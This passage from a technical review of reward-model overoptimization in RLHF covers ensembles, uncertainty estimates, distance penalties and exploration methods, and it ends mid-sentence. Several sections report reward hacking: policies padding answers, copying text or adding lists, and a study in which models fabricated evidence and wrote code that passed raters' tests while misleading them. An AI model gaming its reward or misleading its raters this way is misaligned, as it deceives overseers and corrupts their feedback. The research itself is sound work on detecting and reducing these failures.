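Training doubled the length of the Reddit summaries and of the longest passage they copied from the post. Here it amplified a small tendency in the data, where the preferred summaries were slightly longer and copied slightly more.

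The factuality reward instead made news summaries short and removed most specific details, including numbers. Summaries with fewer claims have fewer opportunities for error, and all the reward models gave them higher rewards.

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute these failures to where ensemble members tend to disagree. Earlier research found that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary, where either response might be preferred, but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimisation moves the policy away from that boundary, into regions where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

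A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose five reward models add 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points for each extra paragraph in an answer, although extra paragraphs actually stop helping after the second. For an answer with ten extra paragraphs, the mean bonus is 10 points and the standard deviation is 1.4. Subtracting the standard deviation leaves 8.6, and the penalised reward keeps rising however long the answer gets. With a variance penalty of λ = 0.5, the reward starts to fall only after 50 extra paragraphs.

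The ensemble members' predicted choices are even less help. They give the longer answer a 69% to 77% chance of winning when it has one extra paragraph, and a 98.2% to 99.8% chance when it has five. The predictions move closer together as the error grows, because a probability can't go above 100%. An algorithm that requests labels where these predictions differ most would therefore skip the comparisons that could expose the error.

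Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that other measures of uncertainty may fail in the same way if they don't account for distance from the training data. They mention, but did not test, Monte Carlo dropout, which gets varied predictions by randomly switching off parts of one network, and the epistemic neural networks that Asghari and colleagues use to guide exploration.

### Why the simulated results looked better

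Coste and colleagues reported that cautious ensembles practically eliminated overoptimization both under best-of-n and under PPO with a small KL penalty. Several design differences help explain the less favourable results on human data.

The source of the labels is probably the most important factor. Averaging and penalties can reduce many of the mistakes that reward models make when they learn from a gold model's labels. People's choices, however, may correlate with length or copying for reasons that don't hold for extreme outputs, and every ensemble member learns the same correlation.

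Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated outputs with PaLM 2, which, unlike a gold model, had no part in labelling the preference data. They also counted lists and characters, which revealed changes that a reward score could miss. They trained a separate policy to convergence for each KL penalty, whereas Coste and colleagues recorded scores during training. A policy partway through training may not yet have found the best way to exploit the reward at that KL divergence.

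Both studies found that ensembles beat single reward models. They differ most on the value of a disagreement penalty under PPO. The penalty added seven or eight points to Coste and colleagues' win rates but made no consistent difference in the human-data experiment. For example, with different pretraining and a KL coefficient of 0.01, the mean scored 2.04 on summaries and the mean minus the standard deviation scored 2.02. One would expect this if the ensemble members shared the remaining errors.

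### Checking one reward model with another

Shared errors also make robustness hard to measure. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a test that needs no new human labels. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained one reward model on each half. They then optimised a policy against the first model and scored it with both. If the first model's score rises faster than the second's, the policy is probably exploiting errors that only the first model makes.

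The two 52-billion-parameter reward models gave the policy similar average scores for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the second model's average score was lower. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones, as in Gao and colleagues' simulated results.

Bai and colleagues warned that the test isn't conclusive, because the two models may fail in the same way. Eisenstein and colleagues' measurements suggest how much this could matter. In their best-of-64 test on summaries, the gap measured with reward models that shared the selecting model's pretraining was only 27% to 47% as large as the gap measured with differently pretrained models, depending on model size. The comparison isn't exact, since Eisenstein and colleagues' models shared fine-tuning data and Bai and colleagues' did not. Still, a small gap between two reward models with the same pretraining is weak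 evidence that either is right.

Bai and colleagues also compared a reward model's predictions with people's choices. When crowdworkers judged policies from different points in training, the improvement was real but clearly smaller than the reward model had predicted. Much of the difference arose because the crowdworkers' conversations were unlike the prompts used in training, so the reward model's errors don't account for all of it.

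### Do fresh human labels correct a shared error?

If a policy turned half its replies into lists and people disliked the lists, they could easily correct it with new comparisons. The error exists because the original data contained few such replies, and the new comparisons would include more of them.

A controlled experiment by Bai and colleagues supports collecting labels on optimised outputs. They trained two policies with the same settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. The first policy's comparisons all came from early models, while the second's were split equally between early models, best-of-n sampling and policies already trained with RLHF. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, and because the amount of data was the same, the benefit came from which responses people had compared.

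New labels don't help if the question put to people leaves out what the model needs to learn. For the harmlessness data, Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to pick the *more* harmful of two responses. A model can learn from those labels what to avoid, but little about what an excellent answer to a harmful request looks like. Many early policies gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed mild displeasure. Bai and colleagues partly fixed the problem by training on more helpfulness prompts, and they planned to ask crowdworkers for the best response in future.

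Raters can also make the same mistake. Gleave and Irving mention a project in which Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries and ended up with a model that simply copied the opening sentences of the source text. Ziegler and colleagues thought that labellers under time pressure had favoured copying because they could use it as a quick sign of accuracy.

Optimisation could make this worse by finding the wrong answers that people are most likely to accept. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of similar size wrote a program to solve a coding problem.

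They trained the question-answering model with PPO against either a reward learned from human judgements of this kind of argument or one learned from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem. This imitated their raters, who typically wrote two or three simple tests.

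The raters were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with Python experience. The readers had three minutes per question, and the students had ten minutes per program and could run it. They judged outputs for 250 questions in each task without knowing whether a model had been through RLHF.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in raters' approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
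| Raters' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, the raters' final judgements were worse than random guessing. If developers had added those judgements to the training data, about two thirds of the wrong answers would have been labelled correct.

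Wen and colleagues checked some simpler explanations. Raters used the full three minutes for both question-answering models and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF, so they weren't putting in less effort. The error rate rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of raters in the three setups, so a few gullible people can't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues trained on the correct answers instead, correctness improved and the models' errors misled raters far less often.

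The trained question-answering model's arguments for wrong answers contained more convincing fabricated evidence and fewer self-contradictions. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that nevertheless passed the raters' own tests. In one example, its program passed 27% of the full set of tests and the untrained model's passed 58%, but only the untrained model's program failed the rater's checks.

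These figures need a strong caveat. In 2026, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, reviewed the study's code and reported major bugs that made the training setup unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking. After correcting the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. Their objection is to this study's evidence, and they don't dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people.

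The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect. It matters less for the narrower finding that human raters approved many wrong outputs from policies that had exploited a flawed reward, because the raters misjudged those outputs even though bugs may have produced the policies. An exploration method that searches widely could also reach such outputs, but how often is unknown.

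*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured four kinds of misleading language before and after RLHF: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). Training raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, but all four kinds became more common on a benchmark called Marketplace. These results are evidence about rewarding immediate approval, which is only one form of human feedback.

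One possible remedy is to show raters a simulation of the possible consequences of a model's advice before they judge it, as in *RLHS* (2025). In a study with online participants, people benefited more from a policy trained this way than from an ordinary RLHF policy, and they rated it higher in hindsight. Seeing the consequences can help raters catch errors that looked fine at first, but only if the simulation is accurate.

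## Other ways to estimate where a reward model is wrong

Reward-model ensembles take a lot of compute to train and run, and they miss errors that all their members share. Researchers have since found ways to measure disagreement with less compute. They have also tried other signs of error, such as how much a response differs from familiar ones, which might reveal these shared errors.

### Ensembles that share a network

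Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a pretrained network and trains small corrections to its weight matrices, each the product of two thin matrices. A rank-16 correction to a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has about 131,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. An ensemble can therefore consist of one large network and a small set of corrections for each member.

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built such an ensemble in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*. They trained the adapters to have a large nuclear norm when placed side by side, to stop them from learning the same correction. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and it grows as the columns point in more different directions. For two columns of length 1, it is 1.41 if they are identical and 2 if they are perpendicular. During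 reinforcement learning, they subtracted a penalty for disagreement from the reward, and they report that this reduced overoptimization on two human preference datasets.

A design that needs less compute puts several small output layers, or heads, on one network. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found that separate linear heads on a shared encoder performed about as well as a full ensemble and saved a great deal of memory and training time. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried both heads and adapters and reported better responses under best-of-n and PPO.

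Sharing a network limits what the ensemble members can disagree about. Suppose a frozen network turns each response into a list of features, and every head computes its score from those features. If two responses have the same features, each head gives both the same score, even if people would strongly prefer one, and adding more heads doesn't change this.

Linear heads can disagree even less. With z fixed, heads trained for long enough on the same comparisons reach nearly the same weights in every direction in which the compared responses differed. They keep their different random starting weights only in directions in which the responses never differed. Their disagreement can therefore show that a feature is new. But if length predicted the labels, the heads will agree on its effect, even for a response far longer than any in the data.

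*RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty estimates, uses heads with two hidden layers and penalises each head for moving away from its random starting weights, which preserves some variety among them. Like Eisenstein and colleagues, it also pulls scores towards zero to keep the heads on a common scale.

Adapters and heads need less compute, but they also lack the variety that comes from different pretraining. They may expose as many errors as an ordinary ensemble, whose members already share their pretraining, but there is little reason to expect them to expose more.

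### Averaging the weights

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, fine-tune several reward models from the same pretrained network and average their weights into one model. This can work because networks fine-tuned from the same starting point tend to stay close enough that their averaged weights also perform well. When the weights differ only slightly, the merged model's score is close to the average of the separate models' scores. In their summarisation experiments, a policy trained with the merged model won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with a single unmerged reward model, with a language model as judge.

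Most of the benefit of ensembles in the human-data experiments came from averaging, so merging the models is an attractive way to get some of it while running only one reward model. But the merged model gives only one score for each response, so developers who discard the separate models can't use disagreement between them as a penalty or an exploration bonus. Merging also requires the models to share the same pretraining, which rules out the more varied ensembles.

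### A distribution for each reward

A network can also estimate a range of possible rewards directly. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) use what they call a Bayesian reward-model ensemble, whose several heads each output a mean and a standard deviation. The policy trains on a mixture of an ordinary reward and the lowest reward in the ensemble, so developers can choose how much weight to give the worst case. Yan and colleagues report better results than ordinary RLHF on several benchmarks.

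A learned standard deviation is hard to interpret. *RewardUQ* explains that adding normally distributed noise to the rewards flattens the Bradley-Terry curve, moving each predicted probability towards 50%. A response that leads by two points with a noise variance of 8 wins about 73% of comparisons, the same as a response that leads by one point with no noise, so the labels for that pair can't distinguish the two cases. If raters split on a response, its standard deviation should also stay large however many labels arrive. The standard deviation is therefore mainly a measure of rater noise, rather than of the epistemic uncertainty needed to justify exploration.

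A Bayesian linear head comes closer to measuring epistemic uncertainty. It keeps the network's features z fixed and estimates how precisely the comparisons determine the weights on them. The uncertainty of a response's reward is

u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), where H = Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI

The sum runs over all comparisons, z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the preferred and rejected responses, and λI is a small constant term that keeps H invertible. Uncertainty is highest in directions where the compared responses rarely differed, as in Zhu and colleagues' error bound for linear rewards.

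This estimate still assumes that the linear model is correct. Suppose the answers in each of 10,000 comparisons differ by one paragraph, and the head learns from them that an extra paragraph is worth one point. It then gives an answer with ten extra paragraphs a bonus of 10, with an uncertainty of only 0.1. If paragraphs stop helping after the second, that bonus is far too large, and the small uncertainty doesn't reveal the error.

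### What conformal coverage promises

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a reward model to predict quantiles of the rating a response would get. For example, the rating should fall below the 0.9 quantile 90% of the time. For that quantile, the training loss penalizes predicting too low nine times as much as predicting too high by the same amount. They use the median as the reward and the gap between a high and a low quantile as the measure of uncertainty.

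Predicted quantiles can be too close together, so Pan and colleagues adjust them with conformal prediction. They hold back 20% of the training data for calibration. For each held-back response, they count how many neighbouring bands between quantiles are needed to cover its actual rating. With 999 calibration responses and a target of 90%, they use the 900th smallest count as the number of bands in every new response's interval. A new response's count is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so the interval contains its rating at least 90% of the time.

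This holds even if the network predicts badly, although the intervals may then be very wide. It requires the new response to be exchangeable with the calibration responses, meaning that swapping them would not change the probabilities. The 90% is only an average over responses. A second theorem gives close to 90% for almost every individual response, given enough data, but it assumes that the predicted quantiles approach the true ones.

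Reinforcement learning breaks exchangeability because it changes which responses appear. Suppose 5% of ordinary responses are padded with empty phrases, and the reward model overrates them so much that their intervals never contain the true reward. If the intervals cover all other responses, overall coverage is 95%, so calibration doesn't reveal the problem. If best-of-n then picks a padded response whenever there is one, coverage falls to 60% at n = 10 and 8% at n = 50.

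If the new policy raises no response's probability by more than a factor of C, the miss rate can grow by at most a factor of C. Best-of-n can multiply a response's probability by up to n. With an original miss rate of 10%, the bound reaches 100% at n = 10, so it guarantees nothing from that point on.

Conformal prediction can allow for a known change in distribution by giving more weight to the calibration responses that the new policy is more likely to produce. The effective number of calibration responses is then roughly the original number divided by the coverage coefficient C(π) from the proofs about caution. If that coefficient is 10,000, then 10,000 calibration responses are equivalent to about one. Fresh ratings of the current policy's responses would restore the guarantee for that policy, but only until training changed it again. Pan and colleagues warn that severe distribution shift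 may make their intervals less reliable, and leave online calibration to future work.

Valid coverage means that the intervals contain the ratings in the data at the stated rate, even if those ratings are wrong. If raters approve code with a hidden fault, a narrow interval around their high rating still counts as correct. The interval's width also includes ordinary rater noise, as the learned standard deviation above does, so a wide interval does not necessarily mean that more labels would help.

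Pan and colleagues designed the intervals for group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method related to PPO. GRPO samples several responses to a prompt and trains on each response's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. In their example, a user asks for a brief, practical tip. A useful answer scores 8 and a long, repetitive one scores 20, which raises the mean of the four responses to 9. The useful answer therefore gets an advantage of −0.15, while the repetitive one gets 1.66.

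Their remedy subtracts the average noise variance, estimated from the interval widths, from the variance of the group's rewards. It calls what remains the signal variance and sets

advantage = signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance of this response) · (reward − mean) / √(signal variance)

Suppose the repetitive answer has a noise variance of 100 and the others have 1. The repetitive answer's advantage falls from 1.66 to 0.40, which is an improvement. But the mean is still the plain average, so the useful answer's reward remains below it, and the useful answer's advantage falls from −0.15 to −0.22. A mean that gave uncertain rewards less weight would handle this better.

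For each method, Pan and colleagues kept the half of the test responses with the lowest estimated uncertainty and measured R², the share of variation in ratings that the predictions explained. On HelpSteer, a set of helpfulness ratings, R² was 0.543 for their method, 0.395 for an ensemble and 0.357 for a random half. On UltraFeedback the figures were 0.794, 0.632 and 0.563. The intervals therefore help to identify reliable predictions on data like the training data. The experiments tested only reward predictions and involved no reinforcement learning, so they don't support the abstract's claim that the method also reduces reward hacking.

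### Distance from familiar responses

Another approach ignores how sure the reward model seems and measures how unusual a response is. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, do this with a reward model called InfoRM. It compresses each response into a short list of noisy numbers, called a latent representation, and predicts the reward from that list alone. Training maximises

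(fit to the labels) − c · (information kept about the responses)

where c sets the price of keeping information. Details that don't help to predict the labels aren't worth their price, so the reward model tends to drop them. In the assistant data that Eisenstein and colleagues studied, lists were as common among rejected replies as among preferred ones, so this method would have little reason to keep list formatting on its own account. It would keep length wherever length predicts the labels, including cases where people don't value length itself.

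Miao and colleagues then measure how far a response's latent representation s lies from those of the initial model's responses, which have mean μ and covariance Σ:

D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

This is the Mahalanobis distance, which is larger for shifts in directions where ordinary responses vary little. If one latent number has a standard deviation of 2 and another has 0.1, a one-unit change contributes a distance of 0.5 in the first and 10 in the second. Miao and colleagues subtract a multiple of D from the reward during reinforcement learning.

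They had GPT-4 label responses as reward-hacked if they were, for example, overcautious, off target, verbose or repetitive. Across four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and 15 datasets, the hacked responses were consistently outliers by this measure. Straight-line distance and cosine distance did not clearly separate them from the other responses. Outliers in a standard reward model's representation did not reliably correspond to hacking either, so the compression seems important to the method.

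Miao and colleagues watch for hacking during training by tracking the share of responses that are so far from the centre of the ordinary responses that fewer than 1% of ordinary ones should be that distant. This share stays low early on and rises sharply as hacking sets in, so developers could use it to decide when to stop. The 1% figure assumes that the representations are normally distributed, so the actual rate may differ. To make that assumption fit better, Miao and colleagues first remove ordinary responses far from the centre, which may lead to more false alarms.

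They compared the trained policies using GPT-4 as judge. The table gives wins and losses for Llama2-7B, with ties making up the rest.

| Comparison | Helpfulness prompts | Harmlessness prompts |
|---|---|---|
| InfoRM against an ensemble's mean | 49.2% – 15.3% | 54.3% – 11.8% |
| InfoRM against an ensemble's lowest score | 44.0% – 17.7% | 49.1% – 16.3% |
| InfoRM against WARM | 61.1% – 12.3% | 56.5% – 10.9% |
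| InfoRM against a standard reward model with a KL penalty | 64.4% – 9.9% | 34.9% – 28.4% |
| InfoRM with the distance penalty against InfoRM alone | 28.2% – 24.2% | 39.2% – 16.3% |
| InfoRM with the distance penalty against InfoRM with a KL penalty | 57.0% – 13.0% | 30.0% – 24.2% |

Much of the advantage over ensembles comes from InfoRM, the compressed reward model. The distance penalty adds little on helpfulness prompts and more on harmlessness prompts, where InfoRM alone still led to some hacking. The ensembles also seem to have run without a KL penalty, although Coste and colleagues needed a small one to stop their ensembles from declining under PPO. On Qwen2.5-7B, a standard reward model with a KL penalty beat InfoRM without one on harmlessness prompts, by 37.8% to 29.7%.

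For all four language models, InfoRM beat WARM on helpfulness prompts more often than it beat the ensemble mean. This indirect comparison suggests that averaging the reward models' weights, as WARM does, may have lost some of the benefit of averaging their scores.

All these figures depend on GPT-4, which both labelled the hacked responses and judged the policies. An exploit that GPT-4 preferred would count as an improvement in the comparisons, and the experiment could not show whether the distance detects it.

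### From curiosity to caution

Reinforcement-learning researchers have long used a similar measure of novelty to encourage exploration. In random network distillation, one network with fixed random weights turns each situation into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict them. The predictions are much less accurate for new situations than for familiar ones, so the agent gets a bonus where the error is large.

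Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, reverse the sign. Their target network is the first ten layers of the frozen reward model. A predictor learns to reproduce those layers' output on the policy's own typical responses, which need no labels. When best-of-n then chooses among new responses, it uses

cautious reward = learned reward − λ · (prediction error)²

Yu and colleagues trained the predictor on responses to GSM8K's school mathematics problems, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They tested it on GSM8K and on two harder benchmarks, MATH-500 for mathematics and BIG-Bench Hard for other kinds of reasoning. The table gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

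| Benchmark | Reward alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

The penalty clearly reduces the damage from the reward model, but the paper's headline gain of 15.5% overstates the benefit because it compares caution's best accuracy with the final accuracy of plain best-of-n. When both use 512 samples, caution is 9.6 percentage points more accurate.

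More surprisingly, choosing the most familiar response and ignoring the reward (middle column) does almost as well as the full method on GSM8K, and better on the other two benchmarks. On BIG-Bench Hard, adding the reward back halves the final accuracy. So the best λ depends on how bad the reward model is for the task, which developers usually don't know.

Formatting explains part of the gain. The prompt asks for the final answer in a set form, and Yu and colleagues note that on easier problems the penalty filters out responses that ignore this format. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong and badly formatted answer first out of 1,000 responses, and the penalty moved it to 996th. In another, a short, correct and properly formatted answer rose from 976th to first. It isn't clear how much of the gain would remain if every response followed the format.

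The choice of target network made a large difference. When the target had random weights, as in the original exploration method, the best accuracy on GSM8K never exceeded that of the reward model alone. Predictors with the same architecture as the target had about half the error of simpler ones but gave slightly lower final accuracy (78.4–80.2% against 81.3–82.2%). Yu and colleagues think this is because the more accurate predictors also learned to reproduce the features of unfamiliar responses.

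### Shared errors and good surprises

Like the chi-squared penalty, a distance penalty could discourage response C from the earlier example, which all five ensemble members overrated, if C is unusual enough. All three reward models that Yu and colleagues tried on GSM8K led to the same rise and fall under best-of-n, so the problem wasn't limited to one of them. But they didn't measure whether the reward models overrated the same responses, and their comparisons don't include a reward-model ensemble. Miao and colleagues compared final policies, so their results don't show that their distance found errors that the ensemble's members shared.

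Some shared errors involve no unusual responses. With one of Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles, optimisation raised the share of replies written as lists from 8% under the initial policy to 50%. Each list may look ordinary, in which case a penalty based on scores for individual responses would miss the change. A KL penalty on the whole distribution would reflect it, because the change implies a divergence of at least 0.61 nats. The two kinds of penalty therefore cover somewhat different failures.

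Distance also doesn't distinguish good unfamiliar responses from bad ones. In the proof that accompanies the caution method, each response is a list of normally distributed features, and the true reward depends only on certain familiar ones. The learned reward scores those features exactly right but also rewards others that have no real value. If the real and false parts of the learned reward have equal variance, best-of-n gets 71% of the true reward of the best of the n responses. With suitable settings, the loss under caution stays bounded while the best available reward grows like √(2 log n), so the share lost shrinks towards zero.

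These assumptions settle both questions in advance. The proof assumes no errors on familiar features, although ensemble members can share a bias there, such as length bias. It also assumes that unfamiliar features have no value, so an original solution can't be good because of an unfamiliar feature. Yu and colleagues present the setting as a simplification.

Some evidence suggests that these penalties leave more room for improvement than older ones. With InfoRM, policies trained under the distance penalty beat those trained under a KL penalty by 57.0% to 13.0% on helpfulness prompts. Yu and colleagues also argue that the chi-squared method of Huang and colleagues is too conservative because it treats all departures from the reference policy alike. Neither study tested responses that were both excellent and highly unusual. Favouring typical responses is sensible on GSM8K, where the model usually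 gets the answer right, but it would work poorly on a problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts.

Developers could update the distance as they collect data, so that good new responses stop counting as strange. This is risky with the caution method because its predictor trains without labels. If developers retrained it on whatever the current policy wrote, a common exploit would soon count as familiar and no longer be penalized, even though nobody had checked it. To avoid this, they would need to retrain only on responses that people had judged.

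### Comparing the estimates

These methods come from separate studies with different models and tests. *RewardUQ* compares four kinds of uncertainty estimate under common conditions:

- 20 small heads on a frozen network
- 8 LoRA adapters
- Monte Carlo dropout with 20 random patterns, applied to a DPO-trained policy
- a Bayesian linear head on a frozen network

It trains them on three preference datasets with about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and evaluates them on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons for testing reward models. Each method gives every response an interval around its reward, and a prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. The ranking score is

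T / (w + 0.2(1 − w)) − F / ((1 − w) + 0.2w)

where w is accuracy, T is the share of all comparisons that the model predicts confidently and correctly, and F is the share that it predicts confidently but wrongly. Suppose accuracy is 80%. A model that is confident about everything scores 0.40. One that is confidently right on 50% of comparisons and confidently wrong on 5% scores 0.46, while one that is never confident scores zero.

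The Bayesian linear head ranked highest in most settings, but it fell behind the small heads when trained on UltraFeedback. The starting model made more difference than the method. Methods with a frozen network did much better when that network had already been fine-tuned as a reward model. When they started from a general-purpose model, they did worse than the adapters and dropout, which can adjust the features during training. Most earlier studies started from general-purpose models, so they might have gained more from changing the starting model than from changing the uncertainty method.

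Part of the gain probably comes from more preference data, since the fine-tuned networks had already learned from about 26 million comparisons, hundreds of times as many as UltraFeedback contains. All the heads also inherit whatever that earlier reward model got wrong.

The ranking score improved less with each increase in model size. Confident correct predictions increased faster than confident errors fell, and *RewardUQ* attributes the score's levelling off to overconfidence. The scores also depend on the width of each method's intervals, which the study set to two standard deviations for the small heads and dropout but half a standard deviation for the Bayesian head.

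The study deliberately leaves out reinforcement learning, to separate the quality of the uncertainty estimates from the complications of training a policy. That makes it a fair test of the estimates on fixed comparisons, but the ranking could easily change on optimised responses. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models disagreed about such responses even though they were almost equally accurate on held-out data. The study also doesn't include InfoRM's distance or the caution method.

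### Searching for overrated responses

Developers can also look for a reward model's errors before they train a policy on it. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) use reinforcement learning to train an attacking policy to write unusual, poor responses that the target reward model scores highly. They found such responses even for a reward model with 340 billion parameters. They then add these to the training data as the rejected responses in comparisons with ordinary ones, and retrain the reward model. They report that the retrained reward models made later RLHF more stable and produced better policies.

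Collecting new comparisons goes further than an uncertainty penalty because it can correct the reward model's errors on a whole class of responses. A penalty leaves those errors in place, so it has to constrain the policy for as long as training continues.

Bukharin and colleagues use a low score from a second reward model to identify poor responses without asking people. The attacking policy's search can therefore miss errors that both models share, as an ensemble can. If both reward models give C a score of 2, the gap between them is zero, so the search won't favour C. For B, which some members scored at 3 and others at −1, the gap can be 4. If B is really worth 3, retraining with B as the losing response trains the reward model to penalise a good response.

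Asking people to judge the responses the search finds would prevent that mistake, if they can recognise a good response. It would also turn the attack into a kind of exploration, in which labellers see responses that one reward model scores highly and another doesn't.

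## Experiments with exploration methods

An exploration method looks for responses worth labelling, whether they turn out better or worse than expected, unlike an adversarial search, which looks for responses that a reward model overrates. Most experiments with exploration in language models have used another model as the labeller, so their results are hard to interpret without knowing who or what judged the trained policy.

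The idea of rewarding disagreement came from control tasks, where Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, used disagreement within a reward-model ensemble as an exploration bonus. Researchers can measure success on such tasks without a reward model, for example by checking whether a simulated robot opened a door. Most uses of language models have no such check, although mathematics is a partial exception.

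### Double Thompson sampling

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) ran an early test with language models in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*. Google's small model Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses to each prompt, and an exploration method chose two of them for labelling. Only the reward model was trained on the labels, while Gemini Nano stayed fixed. The final test was best-of-100 with that reward model.

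A reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro, and trained on human comparisons collected by Bai and colleagues, simulated the human labeller. It correctly predicted 75.5% of held-out choices about helpfulness. It drew each label at random from its Bradley-Terry probabilities, so its labels were inconsistent, as people's are. Two labels for the same pair would agree about 62% of the time on average. The experiments then used the same simulator to measure how often the chosen responses beat Gemini Nano's ordinary ones.

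Dwaracherla and colleagues measured uncertainty with an epistemic neural network, which takes an extra input, the epistemic index z, and gives a different reward for each value of z. They used a simple version, an ensemble of ten small heads on Gemini Nano's frozen features, in which z selects the head. A penalty for moving away from their starting weights kept the heads from becoming too similar.

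An epistemic network with several output heads can separate lack of knowledge from rater noise, which a single reward model can't do. Suppose half the heads give a response a 90% chance of beating a rival and half give it 10%. The average is 50%, the same as for two equally good responses. But the heads' predictions imply a 41% chance that the response wins two comparisons in a row, compared with 25% if the two were equally good, because the response is probably either much better or much worse than its rival. Dwaracherla and colleagues found that their epistemic network predicted the outcomes of pairs of comparisons much better than a single reward model, although the two were about equally good at predicting individual choices.

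They compared four ways of choosing the two responses:

- Passive exploration takes two random responses.
- Boltzmann exploration favours responses with a high learned reward and ignores uncertainty.
- Infomax takes the pair for which the heads' predicted choice probabilities vary most.
- Double Thompson sampling picks a head at random and takes that head's favourite response. It then keeps picking heads until one has a different favourite, which becomes the second response. After 30 failed attempts it takes a random one.

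Double Thompson sampling therefore compares responses that each have some chance of being the best. Infomax may use labels on a response that is clearly not the best if the models disagree about how it compares with another. In the earlier example with five reward models, three rank B first, two rank C first and none ranks A first, so double Thompson sampling always compares B with C. Infomax compares A with B, because the variance of the predicted probabilities is higher for that pair (0.139) than for B and C (0.112).

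If the labeller is reliable, double Thompson sampling can also expose the error that all five models share, which is C's inflated score. The rule selects C because its score is high, even though the models agree about it.

Double Thompson sampling did best overall in the experiment. It needed only about 3,000 labels to match what passive exploration achieved with 30,000. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Boltzmann exploration was the best of the methods without uncertainty estimates, but it also needed many more labels than double Thompson sampling. These results are averages over five random seeds.

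Ensemble disagreement looks more useful here than in Gleave and Irving's experiment, where it did no better than random choice. Both experiments used ensembles built on a single pretrained model. One likely reason for the difference is that Gleave and Irving's algorithm chose among existing pairs of summaries, whereas the algorithm here could choose any two of 100 new responses to the same prompt. The simulator's labels may also have been easier to learn than human labels. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell which reason matters more.

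### Efficient exploration at scale

Asghari and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2024 study, extended this approach to training the language model itself. Their policy was a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma. The training set had 200,000 prompts on subjects such as writing, coding, mathematics and science, and labels arrived in batches of 64. After each batch, they updated both the reward model and the policy slightly.

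Their epistemic network has a main head, which gives the ordinary reward estimate, and 100 pairs of small networks. Each pair consists of a prior network, which keeps its random starting weights throughout training, and a differential network, which trains on the labels. The reward from a pair is the sum of the two outputs. The differential network learns to correct for its partner's random output only where there are labels, so the 100 sums should differ elsewhere. These additions increase the number of parameters by less than 5%.

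For each prompt, the policy writes 16 responses, which make 120 possible pairs. The algorithm sends the labeller the pair for which the 100 networks' predicted choice probabilities vary most. Asghari and colleagues call this information-directed exploration. If all 100 networks give each response in a pair a 50% chance of being chosen, the variance is zero, and the algorithm doesn't request a label for what is probably a matter of taste.

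In one of their examples, the task is to say whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." Only a label on the second pair could teach the reward model about which answer is right, because the answers in the first differ only in wording.

This selection rule is essentially infomax, which performed worse than double Thompson sampling in 2024. The weakness of infomax may matter less here because the policy improves during training, so fewer of its 16 responses are obviously bad. Like other rules based on disagreement, it still can't detect errors that all 100 networks share.

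Uncertainty affects only which pairs are chosen for labelling. The policy trains on the main head's reward estimate, with no bonus or penalty for uncertainty. The final policy is therefore not trained to favour responses because their rewards are uncertain, but it is also not trained with the caution that the theory recommends at that stage.

#### The affirmative nudge

For a response Y compared with another response Y′, the policy update uses the signal

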